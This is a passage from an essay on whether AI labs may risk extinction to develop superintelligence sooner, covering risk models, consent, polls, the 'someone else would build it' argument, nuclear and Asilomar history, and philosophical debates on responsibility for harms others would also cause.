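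He says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not support any particular policy. A commenter on the paper predicted that people would still quote it as a general argument for accelerating AI development. That seems likely, since the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the qualifications that come with it.

### If future generations count

Much of the case for haste disappears if people not yet born matter too. Some people now living would die because of a delay, but humanity would still have its future unless some other disaster struck in the meantime. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

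*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. In the model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year reduces the risk of extinction at launch by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, as in the earlier example, the best wait is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is a little under 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish people who value their own survival would accept higher risks.

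In Jones's model, caring more about the future can raise or lower the extinction risk worth tolerating for AI. If AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls toward zero. If it also lengthens lives, the tolerable risk can rise above 90%, because all future generations would live longer too. But this result is based on comparing the launch of AI with never having its medicine. If people could get the same medicine fifty years later, all later generations would have it either way, and taking a big risk of extinction would only bring it fifty years sooner.

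Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it ends everything that would have come afterward. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his table allows.

### Could people get the benefits another way?

The case for running a large risk now is weaker if narrower systems could deliver the cures. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though it cannot write software or make plans. Bostrom accepts that treatments for aging might come from specialized AI or ordinary research, and says this could justify postponing superintelligence considerably. For example, if people expected age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, waiting another 50 years for a safe launch might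 be reasonable.

A defender of the labs can reply that nobody knows whether narrow systems would be enough. Medical research may require the kind of general reasoning that makes an AI model dangerous, and people will die while researchers find out. That is a fair reason to keep working on medical AI, but a weaker one for making general models more capable as fast as possible, especially since most new treatments have to go through clinical trials, which take years however capable the inventor is.

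The estimates of benefit also tend to come from people with something to gain. Amodei runs a company that sells AI. Bostrom, who doesn't, points out that people who take part in a successful launch might win disproportionate profits and glory. Jones declared no conflicts of interest in 2023 and has since co-written a survey for Anthropic. In his model, though, growth alone justifies little risk when γ is 2 or more. These interests don't prove the estimates wrong, but an overoptimistic forecast does a company little harm in the short run and may help with investors.

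### Who may take the risk?

A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is certain the operation would help. The surgery comparison treats everyone as the patient, so it raises a problem of consent that better estimates of the benefits and risks cannot solve.

The argument from consent starts from the idea that each person has a claim not to be put in serious danger of death by someone else. A good chance of benefit does not cancel that claim. People may turn down favorable bets with their own lives, and a stranger may not place such a bet for them, let alone for the benefit of others. People usually give up the claim by agreeing to the risk. The labs have not asked the world's eight billion people, and those who refused would still be exposed, because extinction would kill everyone. So a lab would wrong people by exposing them to a serious risk of extinction,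 even if the expected value were positive and everyone survived.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, thought his chances of reaching 65 depended more on Amodei than on almost anyone else (Häggström). He found the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances, whether Bostrom or Amodei made it.

The usual reply is that every large technology endangers people who never agreed to it. Trucks kill pedestrians, and chemical plants sometimes poison their neighbors. If one person's refusal were enough to stop a project, there would be no roads or hospitals. Refusing to build AI would also affect people without their consent, since some sick people whom AI might have saved would die.

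This reply shows that individual consent can't be required for every risk, but not that a company may choose this one by itself. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that people may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic roughly fits this description because most people who face the danger also use the roads, legislatures set speed limits, and insurers pay the injured. The risk that each driver adds is also tiny. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as about the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. A 1% chance of extinction would be a hundred times that, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

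A lab might answer that elected governments know about the danger and let the work continue. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. That gives American labs a kind of permission, and a government can often accept risks on behalf of citizens who can vote it out. But Indians and Nigerians would face the same danger without having a vote in the United States.

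The point about sick people is harder to answer. Most moral traditions hold that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue. On that view, a lab may not endanger healthy people to save dying ones. Many consequentialists reject that distinction and judge both choices by their results, which depend heavily on how much a delay would improve safety.

### What the public wants

Polls can show whether the labs could plausibly claim public support, though they can't give consent on behalf of humanity. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization, interviewed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, when "about the right pace" was also an option. The margin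 of error was 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

Polls about superintelligence are rarer. In an October 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the 64% includes both people who would wait and people who would never allow it, so opposition may be less united than the figure suggests. A CBS News poll from September 2026, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, suggests that outright opponents are a minority. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, though most worried that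 AI models would act on their own to harm people.

When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope. The most common fear was job loss, at 64%. Someone can share both the hope and the fear and prefer to reach the same cures more slowly, which is close to what Amodei now proposes.

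People who work at the labs expect much larger benefits from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's responding staff and 39% of U.S. adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The survey took place in August 2026 and covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). An economic model applied to each person's answers implied U.S. growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median member of the public and 17.1% for the median employee.

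The staff may be right, since they work closely with the newest models. People who expect great things from AI are also probably more willing to work for an AI company. In either case, the people taking the risk are much more optimistic about the benefits than most of the people who share that risk. A lab could argue that the public would be more willing to accept the risk if it knew what was coming, but a better-informed public would also know more about the dangers.

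### How good the evidence would have to be

If nobody can obtain everyone's consent, a lab might at least have to meet a high standard of proof. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit (Saunders). He says that anyone making this case should examine the harms as rigorously as the benefits and have independent people review the analysis. He would not accept benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms, because a small mistake could mean that the harms were larger. Ten times might be enough if the people doing the calculation were confident that they had not made a tenfold error.

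With γ at 2, a tenfold margin would cut the maximum acceptable risk in Jones's model from 4.9% to about 0.5% for fast growth alone, and from 29% to about 4% if AI also doubled life expectancy. Under the same margin, Bostrom's simple comparison would still allow a 77% risk if people went on to live for 1,400 years, but only about 5% if they gained 20 years. The 77% limit depends on a medical forecast that nobody has yet been able to test.

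Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a lab might offer for safety. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. The next best is a solid theory that allows precise estimates, as in nuclear physics, where scientists showed before the first atomic test that it would not ignite the atmosphere. He doubts that AI will have such a theory either, so he would look for a detailed safety argument that scientists broadly accept, backed by testing. The weakest evidence is a general feeling, after limited use, that a system is probably fine. He suspects that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the world would have been too high for the atomic test.

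He also demands that labs seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for deciding whether to take the risk, ideally including people outside the United States, and at a minimum involve people who have no money or power at stake. He does not think OpenAI did this. When the company was drafting rules for dangerous models, a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release a system in the "Critical" category, which covered dangers to humanity as a whole. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI promised not to release such a system unless it first reduced the risk. But the main judge of whether it had done so would be the chief executive, who could overrule the company's safety advisers.

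## What does "someone else would build it" claim?

A lab that nobody has authorized to gamble with other people's lives can still argue that the gamble will go ahead without it. If it closed tomorrow, its rivals would train much the same models. Written out in full, this replaceability argument has five steps:

1. If this lab stopped, at least one other developer would build systems of the same kind.
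2. That developer would build them about as soon, and no more safely.
3. So stopping would not reduce the expected harm.
4. A company may go on with something harmful if stopping would not reduce the harm.
5. So the lab may go on building.

People who use the argument often say only that others would build the technology. That doesn't show that stopping would make no difference, because a rival might take two years longer or be more careful, and either could reduce the harm. Whether a company may do harm that would happen anyway is a separate moral question, and someone could agree that it would happen and still answer no.

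### Four versions

Lab leaders make at least four different claims about what would happen if they stopped, and each needs its own evidence.

| If the lab stopped | What would have to be true | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing would change | Rivals are equally capable and careful, and none would change its plans | Whether rivals speed up or slow down in response to this lab |
| Little would change | Rivals are close behind and could take over the lab's staff, customers and funding | How long rivals take to match each new model |
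| A less careful company would lead | Labs differ in how careful they are, and the leader's care affects the outcome | Each lab's safety record, and whether rivals copy good practice |
| An authoritarian state would lead | That state is close behind, would not stop, and would use AI worse | Its chips and models, its plans, and its response to offers of a deal |

The difference between "nothing" and "little" matters because a small part of an enormous harm is still large. Suppose again that the risk of extinction at launch is 20% and that safety work lowers it by a tenth each year. If one lab's exit delayed the launch by three months, the risk would fall by about half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would prevent 40 million deaths on average. The delay would clearly make a difference, though it might not be worth it, because getting medical cures three months later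 would also lead to deaths.

Some of these claims also conflict. If the labs are interchangeable, a careful lab achieves nothing by continuing to build. But a company can say without contradiction that it has little effect on when powerful AI arrives and a large effect on how safe that AI is, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

The claim about authoritarian states is a weak defense of any single lab. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of their Chinese competitors, unless the American lead was so small that losing one company would end it. The claim is a stronger objection to a halt by the whole United States or by all democracies.

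### Who has used it

Sam Altman made this argument in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he was running the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

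Altman does not explain in his email what was wrong with Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk gave a reason in 2016, when he wrote that a win for DeepMind would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. He was complaining more about who would hold power than about careless engineering, and each worry would need different evidence to support it.

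Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) never says outright that others would build the technology. It treats rapid progress as something to prepare for, and argues that safety researchers need frontier models to study, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. This is a good reason to keep a careful lab near the frontier if the frontier will advance at the same speed anyway. If the lab's own work speeds it up, researchers have less time to make the systems safe. Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to accelerate the field. That policy makes sense only if the company thought its own conduct could affect the speed of progress.

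Anthropic has since stated the missing premise in Claude's Constitution, its January 2026 document on how its models should behave. The document argues that powerful AI is coming regardless of any one company's choice, so developers focused on safety should be at the frontier (summarized in Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history*, 2026).

The same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". By this account, one company's decision not to build would change little, though he didn't specify how much. He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how to persuade them to stop. He thought the technology had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, and called even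 substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable".

Eight months later, Amodei wrote that companies must slow down. The January essay had allowed for a "slight moderation" if democracies first denied advanced chips to autocracies, so the two essays do not flatly contradict each other. Still, if companies and governments can choose to change the pace, it was never inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that Anthropic, by acting responsibly, can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, though he admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

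U.S. officials make this argument about China on behalf of the whole country. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Mechanize's founders make the strongest version of this claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But if Mechanize can accelerate automation, its work matters a great deal to someone who would lose her job in 2030 instead of 2045.

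### Everyone is someone else

When AI labs say that others would build powerful AI, they are partly talking about each other. For Anthropic, the others include OpenAI, Google and xAI, and for OpenAI they include Anthropic. If every lab continues because the others would, the claim is true partly because they all act on it.

The history of the labs lends this claim some support. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 so that Google would not build AGI first. In September 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that he and co-founder Greg Brockman shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, and that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. In *How AI Labs Proliferate*, Nielsen jokes that somebody decides none of the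 14 competing labs can be trusted with superintelligence and so starts a fifteenth.

A simple game shows when this kind of reasoning sustains itself. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, imagines two players who each choose whether to build a powerful AI system. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, provided that they survive. But if anyone builds, there is a chance that both lose everything, which she also counts as 10 units. At a 50% risk, the average results for the first player are:

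| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, each player should do whatever the other does if the risk is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, building is the better choice even if the rival holds back, and above 90% it is never the better choice. Grace made up the numbers as an illustration, and in them extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units, the range in which each player should copy the other would run from about 8% to 90%.

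Within that range, a lab has equally good reason to match its rival whether it expects the rival to build or to hold back. Leaders who keep telling one another that nobody will stop therefore help make that true. A leader who thinks the risk is below the range would build even if every rival stopped, so "others would do it" cannot be his real reason.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such talk also gives governments an excuse to do nothing. But when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Agreeing was easy, and none of them wanted to slow down alone, but their agreement suggests that they could choose differently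 if they expected their rivals to do the same.

The circularity objection refutes the claim that the labs, taken together, have no choice. They cannot all say that someone else would build the technology when they make up most of those who could. The objection also undermines the excuse for founders who helped start the race and now describe it as inevitable. If a lab builds only because others would, it should be eager to join an agreement under which nobody does.

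The objection does not show that any one lab could end the race by leaving it. In a bank run, each depositor withdraws because she expects the others to, and together they ruin a bank that might have survived. But one depositor who leaves her savings in the bank does not rescue it. Some developers also have reasons to build that don't depend on their rivals. Mechanize's founders want full automation for its own sake, and investors would want the profits from AI even if no safety-minded lab had ever entered the race.

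Governments can fall into the same circular reasoning. A Chinese official could repeat Bessent's remark with the countries reversed. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the Americans to accept. This would work only if the Americans mean what they say and each country can tell whether the other has kept its word.

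### Does technology follow a fixed course?

As evidence of inevitability, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

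These cases are good evidence that an invention seldom depends on one inventor, but poor evidence that inventors could not have agreed to hold back, since hardly anyone was trying to prevent aluminum or the telephone. A list of inventions also leaves out anything people decided not to invent.

Mechanize's founders consider technologies that governments tried to restrain. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The founders accept that human cloning appears to be a counterexample, though they say it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They exclude nuclear power because coal and gas can substitute for it. Their claim therefore covers only technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages and have no substitute, and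 their main example is nuclear weapons.

Some critics reject this reasoning altogether. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity is not well coordinated now but objects that the founders ignore the possibility that this could change. Taxes can also influence what companies build. Fast Company cites work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that the U.S. tax system favors automation by taxing labor more heavily than machines, and that rebalancing it could raise employment by as much as 4%. Their work concerned robots and other equipment, so it may not fully apply to AI models that companies rent by subscription.

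### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which Altman proposed as a model, began with a fear that someone else would build the weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier.

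The belief that Germany would build an atomic bomb first turned out to be mostly wrong. The U.S. Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that Germany had given up on a bomb by that autumn, after its physicists told him it would take years. German scientists kept working on a reactor but never got one to sustain a chain reaction. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, while the German one had perhaps a hundred scientists. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific leader found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

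The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He intended that the Allies would never use theirs, "not even against the Germans", as he wrote in a 1985 essay quoted by Miller (2005) in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*. Rotblat had doubts at Los Alamos from the beginning, according to *Joseph Rotblat*, but stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb effort long before, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

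*Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why colleagues who shared Rotblat's original motive stayed on the bomb project. Most often they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The project's purpose had also begun to shift while Germany was still fighting. In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

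The lesson for AI labs is limited, because they know far more about their rivals than the Allies knew about Germany. OpenAI and Google sell models that anyone can test, so no lab can reasonably doubt that other companies are building powerful AI. The more useful warning is that work on the project continued after Germany was no longer a rival, when thousands of people had other reasons to finish it.

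How soon someone else can build a technology also depends partly on what the leaders reveal. Work on the American bomb helped to create the next competitor. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design. Withholding results had slowed a competitor in 1940, when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that it could not, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

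The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, as a defender of inevitability can reply, but nuclear weapons later spread much more slowly than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy said he saw the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. Treaties, threats and security guarantees kept many countries that could have built the weapon from doing so, though they did not prevent its invention.

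### Asilomar and other cases of restraint

Biologists did pause some of their research, though briefly. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including any that put genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. Several signers were leaders in the field, and the request covered their own work.

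Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter rules for experiments judged more dangerous. They still ruled out a few experiments. The U.S. National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

The researchers had strong reasons to break the pause, since whoever published first could win a Nobel Prize, and Berg won one in 1980. But the pause lasted only about seven months. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most researchers in the 1970s had worked at public institutions and could speak freely, while by 2008 many worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

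Grace lists other valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, such as geoengineering and genetic changes to human embryos. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison for it. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks people overestimate economic pressure in general. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

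Grace's list refutes the claim that people always build whatever is possible and useful. It is weaker evidence about a single lab, because in many of these cases a government or a whole profession imposed the restraint. Few of the technologies promised anything like the immediate profits of AI. Grace also argues that if AI would very probably kill its makers, it is as useless to build as a machine nobody wants, and developers who understood this would not need a treaty to stop them.

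### How AI differs

The profits are the biggest difference. Nobody could sell atomic bombs on the open market, and recombinant DNA had little commercial value in 1974. Amodei expects AI to earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", and thinks this is why even simple restraints have met so much resistance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about and boasts of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable. But a company that stops gives up far more money than Berg's colleagues did, and rivals have far more reason to take its place.

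The small number of developers gives more hope that restraint could make a difference. Only about four American companies and a few Chinese ones are near the frontier, fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1975. They depend on advanced chips that only a handful of manufacturers can make. But Amodei describes the recipe for powerful AI as "incredibly simple", little more than data and computing power, so if one company left, others might soon enter the field.

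Checking whether others have stopped is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure uranium, and distant instruments can detect a test explosion. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. A large data center is difficult to hide because it needs so much electricity, but an outsider can't easily tell whether its chips are training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access like that of employees at each lab, which he calls the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. An American law could require this of American companies, but evaluators could enter a Chinese lab only if the Chinese government agreed.

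## Does it excuse an act that others would have done anyway?

Even if a rival would build the same systems just as soon and no more safely, a lab that wants to justify continuing still needs the moral premise that a company may take part in a harm it could not have reduced by staying out.

The claim that others would have built AI anyway could serve as a justification or as an excuse. People who justify an act claim it was right, while people who excuse it admit it was wrong but ask for less blame. For example, a man might be excused for driving a getaway car if a robber had a gun to his head. Nobody is forcing the labs to build AI, so their leaders mostly need a justification.

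### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart and Williams took opposite sides on whether consequences alone make an act right or wrong. Bernard Williams, who thought they did not, described a young chemist called George who has poor health, small children and no job, and whose wife's work is putting the family under strain. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the work will go on even if George refuses, and that the post will then go to a man with no such scruples who would probably push the research harder.

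A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also objected to how easily utilitarians reach it. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what the keener man would do as for what he does himself. Williams called this "negative responsibility" and rejected it, because he thought each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. He also thought a utilitarian could not make sense of George's integrity. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and a utilitarian would ask him to drop that commitment as soon as somebody else's plans meant that dropping it would lead to a better outcome.

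Williams allowed that other people's plans can matter. In his companion example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one himself. The villagers beg Jim to accept. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, though not simply because more people would live.

A lab leader who says that a less careful company would take over is making the older chemist's argument. But the labs have a weaker excuse than George, who is poor and would fill a post that already exists. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic created new laboratories and have become very rich from them.

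### Counting only the difference

Consequentialists would ask how much harm a refusal prevents. Let H be the harm a lab would do, r the chance that someone takes its place, and H′ the harm the replacement would do. Refusing then reduces the expected harm by

H − r × H′

If H is 100 and there is a 90% chance that an equally careful rival steps in, refusing prevents an expected 10 units of harm. If the rival would cause 120 units, refusing adds an expected 8. People who say "someone else would do it" usually assume that r is exactly 1 and H′ equals H, so that refusing prevents no harm, but consequentialists in particular should check those assumptions.

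Many consequentialists accept that an act is excused if it really makes no difference to the outcome. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's blog, argues that when everyone else is certain to bring about a bad outcome, there is no point in "delusional attempts to 'cooperate'", and the fault lies with the others. This is sensible advice for one decent person among determined wrongdoers, but it is less comforting when everyone involved follows it, as rival labs might. The post accepts that a moral theory has a real problem if people who all follow it correctly can still do harm together.

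Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, observed that most people would not take the "someone else will" argument very seriously in a case like George's, but that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. He distinguished it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, since people often confuse the two.

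In his example against that claim, a hundred hungry bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later the bandits develop scruples, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover's answer was a "principle of divisibility", which holds that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each person who does one has caused a hundredth of it. He did not apply this to outcomes with a sharp cutoff, such as elections, where one more vote either changes the result or does nothing.

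The principle is a good answer to a researcher who says that her own work improves a model only slightly, but not to one who says that someone else would do the work if she didn't. Similarly, the villager loses the bean either way if another bandit would have taken it.

Glover thought replaceable acts still have side effects, such as the example they set. If everyone accepted the argument, people could use it to rationalize terrible behavior. One possible response, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is to let only a few people know about the argument. Lab leaders have instead repeated it in essays and interviews, which makes it easier for their rivals to use too.

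### Small chances and small effects

Kagan (2011) tried to show that consequentialists can condemn harmful acts that seem to make no difference. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25, so that only one purchase in 25 triggers an order. A shopper who doesn't know whether hers will be the one has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, an average of one death per purchase. Kagan argued that every apparent case of "no difference" works in roughly this way. If a thousand tiny increases in current take a person from comfort to agony, at least one of them must make the pain noticeably worse.

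The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such step. "Painful" could be vague in the way that "heap" is, so that no single increase makes the difference, just as no single grain of sand makes a heap. She also argued that even where a trigger exists, Kagan had not shown that the expected harm is large enough to make each act wrong. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) develops a related point about supply chains. Shops and farms waste and store so much food that a shopper may have good reason to think her purchase is nowhere near a trigger, in which case the average effect of a purchase overstates the effect of hers.

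*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), another post on Chappell's blog, defends the consequentialist by arguing that people misdescribe these cases. Either many contributions each do very little harm or a few do a lot, and the expected result is much the same. *What Is the Point of Helping* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable. The dispute matters more to someone who pays for a chatbot subscription than to a frontier lab, because a lab is one of a handful of developers and spends billions of dollars a year. Its leaders can hardly claim that nobody would notice if it closed. They can still learn from both sides, though. Even a small chance that one lab's exit would cause others to slow down has to count, and dividing the total harm by the number of labs doesn't give the size of that chance.

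### When each would have been enough

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined two people, X and Y, who shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would be guilty of his murder, and anyone planning a killing could avoid guilt by having an accomplice fire at the same time.

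Derek Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself. The group who act wrongly together is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Here that means X and Y but not a bystander. By the same test, if several labs could each build a system that does great harm, and all of them do, the group includes every lab that built one.

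The philosopher Frank Jackson later objected that the pair can have acted wrongly even if neither member did, since neither could have saved the man. His position is consistent, but it is hard to accept when assigning blame. X fired at a man who had a right not to be shot, and Y's bullet did not remove that right. Asking what would have happened otherwise is useful for deciding what to do next, but it is a poor test of who did something, because the answer can depend entirely on a second person whom the first has never met.

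American courts reached a similar view about fires. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railroad's engine had merged with other fires and burned a man's property. The court held that the railroad could be liable if its fire was a substantial cause, even if the other fires would have burned the property anyway. Courts do sometimes reduce damages because the harm would have happened anyway. In 1932 the New Hampshire Supreme Court considered a boy who had lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a badly placed electric wire and died from the shock. If the fall would have killed him, the court said, the power company owed little or nothing for the loss of his future earnings. The fall was an accident, though, and a company that points to a rival's willingness to do the same wrong has a much weaker claim to reduced damages.

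In most disputes about AI, the labs, unlike the two gunmen, do not all finish at the same moment. If one lab builds a dangerous system that another would have built a few months later, only the first lab caused the harm. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the losses of the energy company Enron. He said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him any more than it would excuse a murderer.

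### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. On this view, a lab that builds a dangerous system might be doing harm, while a lab that stops only fails to prevent its rival from doing harm. A lab might therefore have to stop even if the total harm stayed the same. This fits a claim people could make against each lab separately, that nobody may put them in serious danger of death without their consent. Another lab's plan to violate that claim does not give the first lab permission to do so.

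The view is harder to defend when philosophers have to define harm. On a common definition, an act harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. By this definition, a lab doesn't harm a worker by putting him out of work if a rival would have done so on the same day. But neither gunman would have done any harm either, which is a good reason to reject the definition or at least add exceptions. It is also unclear whether a lab "does" all the harm that follows from its products, since employers decide whom to lay off and a criminal who misuses a model makes his own choice. Still, a company plays an active part if it foresees those choices and sells the product that makes them possible.

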